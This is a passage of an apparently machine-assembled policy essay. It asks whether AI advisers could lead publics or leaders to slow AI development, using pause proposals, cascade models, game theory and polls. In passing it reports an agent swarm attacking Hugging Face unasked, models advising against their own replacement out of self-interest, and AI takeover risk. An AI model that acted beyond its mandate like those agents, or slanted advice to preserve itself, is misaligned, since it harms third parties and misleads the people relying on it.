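# Informing the Public or Advising Leaders: Two Routes from AI Tools to a Slowdown in AI Development

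## Two routes from AI tools to a slowdown

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and politicians have argued over whether the firms that build advanced artificial intelligence should slow down. Most of the debate is about laws, treaties and the conduct of a few companies. A smaller, newer part concerns AI systems as sources of advice. Many people already ask these systems about their health, work and the news, and ministers and chief executives can do the same. If the answers about AI itself were honest and well reasoned, they might help people choose a slower pace, either because an informed public pressed for one or because leaders took the advice themselves.

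### Why anyone would want more time

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies also use their finished models for research into the next ones, which is where the worry about speed starts. Goldhaber writes in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, an essay on AI advice, that once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems, progress might accelerate and capabilities rise very fast. This is usually called an intelligence explosion. The process behind it is a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. A better model does research faster, and the research yields a still better model sooner. If each round takes less time than the last, the pace keeps rising. But chips take time to make and large experiments take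 time to run, however clever the researcher, so the loop could also continue without leading to an intelligence explosion.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and Claude did not work without people in any measured area, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude study how each was done, and had a separate Claude model grade the automation. The 26% is therefore Anthropic's estimate of its own work, graded by its own product. Also in September, Anthropic's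 chief executive asked for a slower pace. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that he agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Donald Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. On 30 November, Amodei and Altman published further proposals, Amodei for federal legislation and Altman for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

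Amodei thinks there was no good use for extra time in 2023, when people first proposed a pause, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling them. Now, he believes, even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He points to an incident in July 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI firm Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. He worries that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also argues that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that public deliberation takes time.

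Others think a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls the safety standard Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is itself racing.

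One objection to a slowdown is that any delay to useful AI may delay some cure. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Another is the fear that a country which slows down will lose the lead to one that does not, usually China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this, estimating that Chinese developers trail American ones by six to seven months. They would trail by 13 to 14 months without the advantage of following closely behind, which lets them learn from released models and reuse proven methods. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to draw on. On this analysis, direct limits on American companies would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

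The estimate is rough, but a lead of some months might allow a slowdown of some months. It cannot allow the many years of slowdown that Lifland has in mind, so he wants an early pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal. Others accept the need for care but doubt the need for rules. Ghaffary reports that Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued in September that companies would pace AI safely on their own.

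### Restraint, slowdown and pause

Restraint is a deliberate decision to develop or release AI more slowly, under limits, or not at all. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. A developer that stopped at such a threshold would be exercising restraint even if it had moved at full speed until then.

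In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for slowing AI development through "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. His main suggestion is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. Research would continue with older tools. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

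A pause temporarily stops a defined kind of work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next leading model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues.

The harsher word need not buy more time. Lifland and his colleagues put these measures through their model of AI progress:

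| Measure | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | 2–3 days to the arrival of dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day waiting period, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |

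These figures are midpoints of very wide ranges from one group's model, and the group thinks its figure for the pretraining pause is slightly too low. Still, the gap between the first row and the second is large because the two measures stop different work for different lengths of time. A six-week pause in pretraining lets the rest of the research continue, while a waiting period delays the use of each new model for building the next. People who support or oppose "a pause" without asking which work stops may be arguing about a delay of only a few days.

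### A voter and a minister

An AI adviser is an AI system that someone consults for judgement about what to believe or do, not just for facts or drafting. On the public route, AI tools help many people understand AI risk, and public pressure then changes policy. On the leader route, which some call the elite advisory channel, AI advice goes directly to decision-makers in governments or AI companies. Goldhaber sketches a hopeful scenario for each route.

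A bus driver in Ohio might hear on the radio that AI now leads a quarter of the research at an AI company, and ask the assistant on her phone whether she should worry. A good answer gives her the figure and mentions that the company's own model did the grading. It also explains why some people in the industry want a slower pace, and why others think that would delay cures or help China. Forethought, a research organisation, describes tools that would let her trace a claim to its source or look up how often a speaker has been right.

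Suppose she concludes that the danger is real. She may still want her country to keep developing AI, because her brother has an illness that faster research might cure. Or she may come to want a limit, and then she has to act on that by writing to her representative, saying so at work, or voting on it, perhaps against a candidate whose views on wages she prefers. If she thinks nobody around her agrees, she may well keep quiet. Even if millions of people act, Congress still has to pass a law and a president has to sign it.

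A European science minister might have one evening to prepare for a cabinet decision on whether to support an international limit on the computing power that companies may use to train AI models. He asks an AI adviser for the strongest case on each side, an estimate of how much time the limit would gain, and what would happen if China or the United States stayed out. (Forethought's list of tools includes automated "deep briefings" for high-stakes decisions, which would be much the same thing.) He too could change his mind about the danger but keep his policy, because his party has promised a region a data centre. If he does change his policy, he has to argue for it in cabinet, which would somewhat weaken his standing with the finance minister. Even if the cabinet agrees, its decision has little effect by itself, because his country has no frontier developer and the limit has force only if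 the countries that do have them accept it.

Advising leaders is the shorter route, but a single mistake has larger effects. If an AI adviser tells a minister what he appears to want to hear, a national position may be based on flattery. A large public has some protection, because people misunderstand things in different ways and their errors partly cancel. That protection is lost when the errors share a source, as they can when millions of voters consult the same few AI assistants. Forethought warns that if people come to deal with the world mainly through AI systems, influencing many of those systems at once could be much easier than influencing as many people.

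The same essay draws a related distinction between raising the epistemic floor, which means improving everyone's grasp of what is true, and raising the ceiling, which means improving the very clearest thinking. The public route clearly relies on raising the floor. The leader route is harder to classify, because it relies on improving the judgement of whoever holds power, and those people are not always the clearest thinkers. The two routes also influence each other, since even a minister with an excellent briefing reads the polls, and a voter may take her view of AI from a minister's speech.

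### Five steps from advice to a decision that binds

Both stories pass through the same five steps.

| Step | What has to happen | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | The AI adviser gives an accurate answer that bends neither to the user's wishes nor to its maker's interests | Tests of AI advice for bias and flattery; theory, on whether sound advice would favour restraint at all |
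| Changed belief | The user comes to see the risk differently, or to see differently what other people think of it | Controlled experiments with the public; field experiments with officials |
| Changed preference | The user comes to want a slower pace or a limit | Surveys; experiments that measure policy views before and after |
| Action | The user votes, speaks, organises or decides accordingly | Surveys of how much the issue weighs with voters; elections; field experiments with officials; case reports |
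| Binding decision | A law, regulation or agreement takes effect that developers cannot drop on their own once it becomes costly | The political record |

Sound advice need not favour a slowdown. Goldhaber, who opposes an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, insists that nobody should build advisers to push a particular policy, because people would not trust an adviser whose developer had fixed the answer in advance. He allows that wise advisers might not favour a halt. So the routes lead to restraint only if good reasoning supports it, and someone who thinks a slowdown is a mistake could hope that better advisers would talk the public out of one.

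People can easily treat evidence for one step as evidence for the next. A poll can find that most people want caution without showing how they came to want it or whether they would change a vote over it. An experiment may show that a conversation with an AI system shifts beliefs that afternoon, but not what the same people will think on election day. If, for illustration, each of the five steps had a 70% chance of success, given success at the steps before it, the whole chain would succeed about 17% of the time (0.7^5). One weak step can make success unlikely even when the others are strong. If four steps each had a 90% chance and the other had a 10% chance, the chain would succeed less than 7% of the time.

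A slowdown, a new law or a company leader's change of mind counts as evidence for either route only if AI tools helped to bring it about. Amodei, for example, says the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a slower pace is needed, and neither of these is advice from an AI system.

The last step also has to come in time. In September, The Indian Express reported, Amodei said that laws can take a while to pass and AI is moving fast, so companies should agree on voluntary standards in parallel. By the end of November, according to UA.News, he was arguing that only law could make companies comply across the board. A voluntary measure such as Anthropic's delay to its pretraining binds only one company, and only for as long as its leaders keep to it. Goldhaber fears a similar delay at the start of the chain. Building trustworthy advisers may take longer than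 building systems that are merely more capable, in which case sound advice would arrive after the intelligence explosion it might have helped people avoid.

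## Theory: why informed publics or advised leaders might choose restraint

Even if trustworthy advisers arrive in time, they may not affect the pace of AI development. People could ignore them, or different advisers could give opposite advice. Goldhaber therefore sets three conditions. People have to turn to AI advisers and trust them. The advisers have to deserve that trust, which for him means that they consistently use reliable methods for finding out what is true and avoid deceiving themselves. They also have to have enough of those methods in common that one adviser, or its user, can rely on another's reasoning. If these conditions hold and an intelligence explosion really is dangerous, he argues, advisers would tell people to avoid one, and humanity could coordinate around that advice.

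### Advice that could have gone the other way

Much depends on the condition about shared methods. An honest adviser could tell the bus driver in Ohio that the danger is real, but her own conclusion gives her little reason to expect anyone else to act. If she knows that people elsewhere are asking the same questions of systems that reason equally well, she can expect many of them to reach the same view, and they can expect it of her. Goldhaber wonders whether good reasoning alone would guarantee this. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann shows that ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot keep disagreeing. Neither people nor AI systems are ideally rational, so Goldhaber keeps shared methods as a separate requirement.

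Agreement among advisers can also mislead, because their errors may share a source. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden suggests that groups with different political loyalties could each train a truth-seeking system and see whether the answers converge. Agreement would then be stronger evidence that the answers are right, though systems that learned from the same internet would still share some mistakes.

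Goldhaber's warning against advisers built to advocate a policy has a similar basis. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic. Her adviser is honest but fallible, and warns her 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not. When it warns her, she should raise her estimate to 50%, because a true warning (0.2 × 0.8) and a false one (0.8 × 0.2) are equally likely. If a developer has trained the adviser to warn in every case, she should stay at 20%, because she would get the warning whether or not the danger was real. An activist who secretly built such a system might persuade people for a while, but once they found out, they would have reason to discount honest warnings from other systems too.

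The same reasoning applies to a company that trains its assistant never to worry anyone. In a follow-up essay, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber expects developers to have an incentive to train away any concerns their models express about AI development. Reassurance from such a model is no evidence that the work is safe. He also cites a point by David Mannheim that gives listeners a reason to discount warnings. A model that helps build its successor is working on its own replacement, so if it has any interest in its own survival, it might advise against the work whether or not it was dangerous to people. Wei Dai, in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), describes a better motive. AI systems with enough strategic sense might recognise that they are not yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy for self-improvement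 to be safe, and might help people bring about a pause. Dai adds that this approach could backfire if the systems are not aligned.

Besides the slow pace of building good advisers, Goldhaber lists five doubts of his own. Advisers may give each user a more convincing version of what that user already believes. Political or commercial bias may affect their advice. Many groups will claim that their AI is truthful, and buyers may be unable to tell which claims are honest, a problem he calls "truth-washing". People who rely on advisers may gradually stop making their own decisions. And even if the advice is good, it may be too hard to verify this.

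The difficulty of checking the advice is the hardest of these doubts to answer. A forecaster who is wrong about next month's inflation soon finds out and can adjust, but nobody can score advice about an intelligence explosion until one has happened. Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, hopes to get around this by finding out which ways of reasoning work on questions with known answers, then applying them to questions without known answers. He also suspects that dangerous technologies come with better feedback than policy analysis does, in which case AI would learn to build them before it learned to advise on them.

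### How a crowd of 100 can stop at one

In Goldhaber's scenario for the public route, which he calls "public preference cascades", everyone has a trusted AI adviser, and developers have largely solved sycophancy. The advisers tell people that most of them stand to lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. They also infer that other people's advisers are saying much the same. Soon everyone knows that everyone else knows about the danger too, and a supermajority from all kinds of backgrounds turns against the race to superintelligence, with more force than a poll or petition could have.

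A preference cascade is a rapid public shift in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next to do so. The standard account of how one starts, or fails to start, comes from the sociologist Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks and that person joins too. His main example is a riot, but he means the model to cover strikes, voting and other choices between two options.

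Imagine 100 people in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. One person is now acting, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two are then acting, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

Suppose someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1. The person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody follows, because everyone else needs to see at least two people acting. The number of rioters falls from 100 to 1, even though the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51.

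In Granovetter's notation, r(t) is the share of people acting at time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when r = F(r). The abrupt change also occurs without evenly spaced thresholds. Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2.

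For AI, the act might be publicly demanding a slowdown. A poll of average opinion could not show whether a crowd would move or stall, and it would not be enough for AI tools to make people somewhat more willing to act on average. In the stalled crowd, an assistant that lowered thresholds from 60 to 50 would change nothing. But if it helped just one person with a threshold of 2 to act after seeing only one other person act, everyone would end up acting.

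One missing person is unlikely to decide a nation's politics. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with people who sometimes act a little early or late and who can also drop out. Even in a version where the average error was only 3%, the extreme sensitivity to who was in the crowd largely disappeared, and a small amount of chance could start a cascade in a group that had too few people willing to go first. Both effects grew stronger in larger groups. Among millions of voters, then, a cascade probably stalls only if there is a wide gap in the thresholds, such as very few people whose thresholds fall between 5% and 20% of the country.

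People also do not see what everyone in the country is doing. Granovetter found that when friends counted for more than strangers, the crowd with evenly spaced thresholds usually ended with one rioter instead of 100, because the next person in line might not know the people already rioting. An AI adviser could help by telling people what is happening beyond their own circles. But these results come from calculations and simulations. Granovetter did not test his model on real crowds, and nobody has measured the thresholds of people who want AI to slow down.

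### What the polls leave hidden

Granovetter assumes that people can see what others are doing, but they often don't know what others want. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) asked why the revolutions in France, Russia and Iran surprised almost everyone, including the revolutionaries. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, the CIA judged his position very secure.

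Kuran starts by distinguishing a person's private preference, which they would reveal in a secret ballot, from the preference they express in public. Supporting the stronger side brings rewards and safety, but hiding one's real view means giving up some integrity. Someone who dislikes the government will keep supporting it in public as long as the rewards matter more to them than the lost integrity. If most people do this, most others seem loyal to each of them. Kuran's later article on Eastern Europe, *Now out of Never*, describes governments that looked invincible because the people who despised them kept quiet.

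Whether people openly support an opposition therefore depends partly on how much support they expect it to have. In one of Kuran's examples, nobody openly supports the opposition and nobody has a reason to start. If people came to believe that more than 20% were on its side, the most discontented would switch, others would follow, and support would climb to 100%. In another example, expected support has to pass 50%, and actual support then settles at 80%. In a third, no change in expectations would be enough, because too few people privately want change.

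Private opinion alone cannot start the process either. Kuran shows a case in which a fifth of the population wholeheartedly favours the opposition, yet nobody supports it publicly because the first to do so would suffer too much for it. An AI tool that did no more than convince many people of the danger might leave them in the same position.

The comparison with AI has an obvious weakness. Kuran's citizens hide their views, and he thinks an ordinary person is unlikely to run a poll to find out what others think, since polls cost money and most of the benefit goes to others. But polling organisations have been publishing polls since 2023 that show majorities in favour of caution about AI, and Americans who want a slower pace can say so without fear of punishment by the state. If hidden opinion were the main obstacle, the polls should already have removed much of it.

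So AI tools would have to add something that a poll does not. They might raise the issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to people when they vote or act. The bus driver may want AI to slow down and still care more about wages. In Granovetter's terms, her threshold is high because acting means giving up something she values more, and learning that her neighbours agree with her does not change that. An adviser could lower that threshold by showing her, if it is true, that the pace of AI affects her own job or safety.

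People also need something definite to demand. In Granovetter's model, people choose only whether to join, whereas "caution" could mean a pause in training, a waiting period for new models or a rule about liability. If half of a crowd is calling for a pause and the other half for a waiting period, someone who would join either campaign once it had 60% support joins neither. An AI adviser could explain how the proposals differ and which would provide more time. But it could also divide support further if it designed a slightly different ideal policy for every user.

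Second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what other people believe or want, also matter. A published poll does not help someone who has never seen it, or who has seen it but assumes that her neighbours have not. AI assistants could correct this by giving millions of people the same accurate figure. But accurate figures may also discourage people from acting. Suppose a woman would join a campaign if at least 30% of people were ready to act, and she wrongly thinks that 40% are. If an honest assistant tells her that most people agree with her but only about 5% are ready to act, she has a good reason not to join.

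Cascades are also hard to predict. Kuran argues that revolutions look inevitable afterwards because they expose conflicts that people had hidden. While such conflicts stay hidden, a public on the verge of a cascade can look just as quiet as one that will never turn. The theory gives a reason to think that a sudden turn against fast AI development is possible, but no way to estimate when it would happen or how likely it is.

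### A leader's calculation

A few informed leaders could in principle act without waiting for the public. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, wants people to demonstrate good AI advice early, particularly to governments and the companies that build frontier models. When AI that can do almost all economically relevant work first appears, he expects these groups to have the best access to it, and so to be best able to turn it into good advice. Their decisions are also the ones he most wants to be well informed. If they have already seen what such advice can do, they may invest in it and prepare.

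He believes that most of the risk of AI seizing power comes from "unforced errors". Hardly anyone powerful wants this to happen, but many underestimate how likely it is. If people had well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover would fall by more than half. This is a bold personal judgement because it assumes that leaders who understood the danger could act on it.

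His practical advice is more tentative. He would start outside government, where he expects less friction, and bring the tools to officials once the tools work well, though he calls this a weakly held guess. For companies, he suggests building the tools inside them, or building from outside while consulting their staff closely. He is unsure that demonstrations would persuade anyone, since leaders may rely on their general impression of how clever the models are. He also doesn't want leaders to keep the advice to themselves, and thinks wide access is probably good.

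An invented calculation, which comes from no published study, shows what advice and public pressure could each do to a leader's choice. A leader can race ahead with AI or hold back. Racing brings a gain B if all goes well and a loss L if there is a disaster, which the leader thinks has probability p. Racing also has a political cost C, because some voters will punish it. Holding back counts as zero. Racing is then worth (1 − p)B − pL − C, and the leader races if this is above zero, which means:

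p < (B − C) / (B + L)

Let B be 10 and L be 40. With no political penalty, the leader races if p is below 10/50, or 0.2. A political penalty of 5 lowers that threshold to 5/50, or 0.1.

| Leader's estimate of disaster (p) | No political cost (C = 0) | Political cost of 5 (C = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Races | Races |
| 0.15 | Races | Holds back |
| 0.25 | Holds back | Holds back |

Advice changes p, and public pressure changes C. Take a leader who initially estimates p at 0.05 and faces no public pressure. He still races if an adviser persuades him that p is 0.15 or if voters add 5 to C, but he holds back if both happen. In this range neither route is enough alone, so testing only one might wrongly suggest that it was useless.

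Advice can fail because the leader does not believe it, or because he believes it but has enough to gain that he proceeds anyway. If B were 40 instead of 10, he would accept a risk of up to 50%. Public pressure can fail because it is too weak. If he puts the risk at 5%, the political cost would have to exceed 7.5 to stop him. Pressure from voters who would punish him for falling behind another country may also offset pressure from those who would punish him for racing.

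The danger may also be low. Suppose the true probability of disaster is 0.02 but a nervous leader believes it is 0.25. He holds back, but an honest adviser would correct his estimate, and he would then race. On these figures he would be right to race, because racing has an expected value of 9 before any political cost. A frightened public that imposed a cost of 10 would prevent it. Public pressure can therefore also stop a leader from racing when racing is the better choice.

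Pressure that overrides the leader's own calculation can still be justified, because he may count only the part of a disaster that would fall on him or his country. If the full loss were 90 instead of 40, the right threshold would be 10/100, or 0.1, the same threshold that a political cost of 5 produces. Voters who could suffer losses that the leader ignores can make him act as if he had counted them.

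### When a rival may race anyway

The calculation leaves out rivals, and holding back has a value of zero only if no rival takes advantage of it. thezvi argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that under strong competition a country or company may have to choose between losing and deploying superintelligence itself. If falling behind counts as a loss of 10 for the leader, the probability of disaster above which he stops, with no political penalty, rises from 0.2 to 0.4. A leader whose adviser has convinced him that the chance of disaster is 25% would then race, although he would have stopped without rivals. His restraint also removes less of the danger if a rival's racing could cause the same disaster.

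In Goldhaber's scenario for leaders, "stable game theory", every government listens to AI advisers. Each government has a reason to sabotage or attack the others' AI systems before someone gains a decisive advantage, a situation he compares to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Good advisers would show all the governments the incentives they face, which actions are dangerous and what they could gain by agreeing. Each government would know that the others were considering similar advice. The advisers would also help design hardware and institutions that let countries verify that others were keeping their promises.

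The hope depends on which game the countries are playing. In a stag hunt, a standard game-theory puzzle, two players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone does worst. The following numbers, again invented, show what one country gets.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

The country does best by matching its rival. If the rival holds back, holding back gives the country 4 rather than 3, but if the rival races, racing is better. With these payoffs, the country should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Correct advice that raised this confidence on both sides could be enough to produce restraint.

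If an adviser tells a country's leaders that racing alone is safe and profitable, the 3 becomes a 5, and racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If both countries see it this way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races although both would prefer that neither did. Goldhaber's follow-up essay warns that this could happen, with some groups listening to cautious models while others race ahead, unless institutions such as structured debates can settle the differences between advisers. Even if only one country is reckless, the cautious one would expect it to race and would do better to race as well.

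This makes shared methods even more important for governments than for voters, and harder to achieve. A government is likely to keep its best adviser secret for the same reasons it keeps its intelligence secret, so its rival cannot know what the adviser recommended or whether the leaders listened. The part of Goldhaber's scenario about verification therefore seems more promising than the part about wisdom. If inspectors can check how a rival uses its computing power, a country has grounds for confidence even if it doesn't trust the rival's AI.

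### Voters who follow leaders, and advisers with owners

Leaders may help shape the public opinion that puts pressure on them. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that much of public opinion begins with elites (politicians, officials, journalists and experts). People who follow politics closely receive more elite messages and tend to accept those from their own side, so they move together when elites agree and divide by party when elites do.

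If Zaller is right, better-informed voters might not unite in pressing for restraint. Amodei and Altman have asked for limits and Trump has called the fears a hoax, so voters who learn more about the debate may also learn which side they are supposed to be on. An AI adviser might weaken this effect by giving people reasons that are not tied to a party, but an elite company trained it, and much of what it knows comes from elite writing. Leaders also play a large part in Kuran's account of cascades, where they publicise hidden discontent, shape private opinion and make it more rewarding to join. If another politician gave voters the idea of restraint, a leader who fears those voters still has to take them into account, but AI tools deserve less of the credit.

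Private advice to leaders raises a different worry. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes how whoever has the best tools for understanding the world could use them to gain money or political success, and then use these to stay ahead. A government with an excellent AI adviser might use it to slow AI development, or to outmanoeuvre its opponents at the next election. There is also a question of legitimacy if a minister defers to a system that nobody else can examine. Even if the decision is good, voters can't challenge the reasoning behind it as they could if he published his reasons.

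Finnveden's reply is to spread access. He argues in his Forethought essay that if the tools become powerful enough, it could be essential for companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that each can check the others. He also suggests, in an earlier list of projects, a nonpartisan agency that would use frontier AI to advise on policy. His model is the Congressional Budget Office, which was set up in the 1970s partly so that Congress would depend less on budget figures from the executive branch. He thinks people would find it easier to agree on such a body before they know what its AI will conclude. It may be getting too late for that on the pace of AI, since prominent politicians and company heads have already taken sides. An adviser on superintelligence would also lack the budget office's track record, which comes from forecasts that can be checked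 within a few years.

Giving everyone an adviser avoids that concentration of power among leaders, but may create another among the companies that run the advisers. Finnveden expects AI to become much better than people at persuasion, and fears that people's beliefs could come to depend more on what the controllers of AI systems want than on what is true. Some users might ask their assistants to shield them from views they now find repugnant, and so never discover that they were wrong. Forethought adds that a mediocre or manipulative tool could win trust early and keep it by recommending itself over its rivals.

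Experiments can test whether today's systems change people's minds. In principle, though, the success of advice depends more on the truth than the success of mere persuasion does. Finnveden would like AI to be much better at convincing people of true things than of false ones, and he suggests a way to detect the opposite. People would talk with an AI system about a subject and then answer factual questions about related matters. If they do worse than people who never had the conversation, the system may be misleading them, even if they enjoyed its advice.

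## Surveys: what people say about the pace of AI

Most Americans already say AI is developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Among Democrats, 76% thought development was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

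Polls since 2023 have found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast or want it to slow down. In 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. Vox reported that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, so the figures can't be used to tell whether opinion has changed over time.

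These surveys measure which side people take on the pace of AI, but not how important the issue is to them or how firmly they would hold their position if caution meant giving something up.

### How the question changes the answer

Several pollsters have asked questions that mention a trade-off, a rival or a rule. For Fox News, a Democratic and a Republican firm interviewed 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, most of them by telephone. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covers a question from the Axios Harris 100 Poll. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico in mid-September 2026, just after Amodei first asked for a slower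 pace. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the results.

Two organisations that want tighter control of AI have also run surveys. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted in autumn 2025. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from June 2026. Most of its questions made respondents choose between two policies, each paired with its strongest objection.

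| Poll | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Axios Harris, 2025, in The Daily Beast | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly | 77%, 23% |
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | Maintain safety and security rules even if development is slower, or develop as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80%, 9% |
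| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10, 2 in 10 |
| Politico, September 2026, in The Blaze | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue | 48%, 31% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63%, 17% |
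| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21%, 66% |

Telling people that caution would mean slower progress does not seem to reduce support for it. If anything, support is higher in the Axios Harris and Gallup questions than in AP-NORC's, probably because the first two offer no middle answer and people who are content with the present pace can still prefer care to haste. Gallup's wording also favours the cautious side a little, because to "maintain" rules sounds like keeping things as they are. The pollsters did not ask which rules people had in mind.

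Mentioning China has surprisingly little effect on answers to the Fox News question. But the careful option did not warn that the United States might fall behind, so people could choose it and still expect their country to lead. Many seem to want both caution and a US lead. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep the rules even if that meant slower development, so at least 59% must have said both (80 + 79 − 100). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a similar mixture in a September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults. Americans want to slow AI down and very few want to stop it completely, yet most think the country must develop it faster than China does.

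Whether these wishes conflict depends on how long the slowdown lasts compared with the American lead. No question in the table asks people whether they would accept Chinese leadership in AI in exchange for caution, which is the choice that opponents of a slowdown say people face.

Support for a pause varies much more than support for careful development. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% favoured a pause and 22% were undecided. Bryson Gillette found higher support, but its respondents could support several approaches at once, including contradictory ones. Among respondents who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

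The AI Policy Institute's two questions about a ban are the most revealing. The ban would have barred systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which makes it a pause. Far more respondents chose the ban than no regulation, but when the alternative was mandatory standards, far more chose the standards. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That statement sets a higher threshold than the ban did, but respondents also weren't offered a competing proposal.

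The institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of the unregulated option more than a wish for a ban. That seems right, but it does not make the 21% a more accurate measure of support for a pause. The 21% includes only people who prefer a pause to standards, and many of the others might accept a pause if Congress offered nothing else. Without binding federal limits, voters are closer to choosing between a pause and no regulation than between a pause and standards.

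Support remains high but varies when people are asked about particular rules. In the institute's survey, support ranged from 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models to 71% for mandatory safety testing before release. Respondents preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. All of these polls predate Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models, so they cannot show whether people would support it.

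Answers about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, follow a similar pattern. Given a choice between a local data centre with no AI rules and no data centre, 57% of the institute's respondents chose no data centre. When the data centre came with safety rules and job protections, 38% did. The institute also says that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a data centre with such rules, but these figures match the question in which the only alternative was a data centre without rules. When people could refuse the data centre altogether, 47% chose the version with rules.

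### Who answers and who pays

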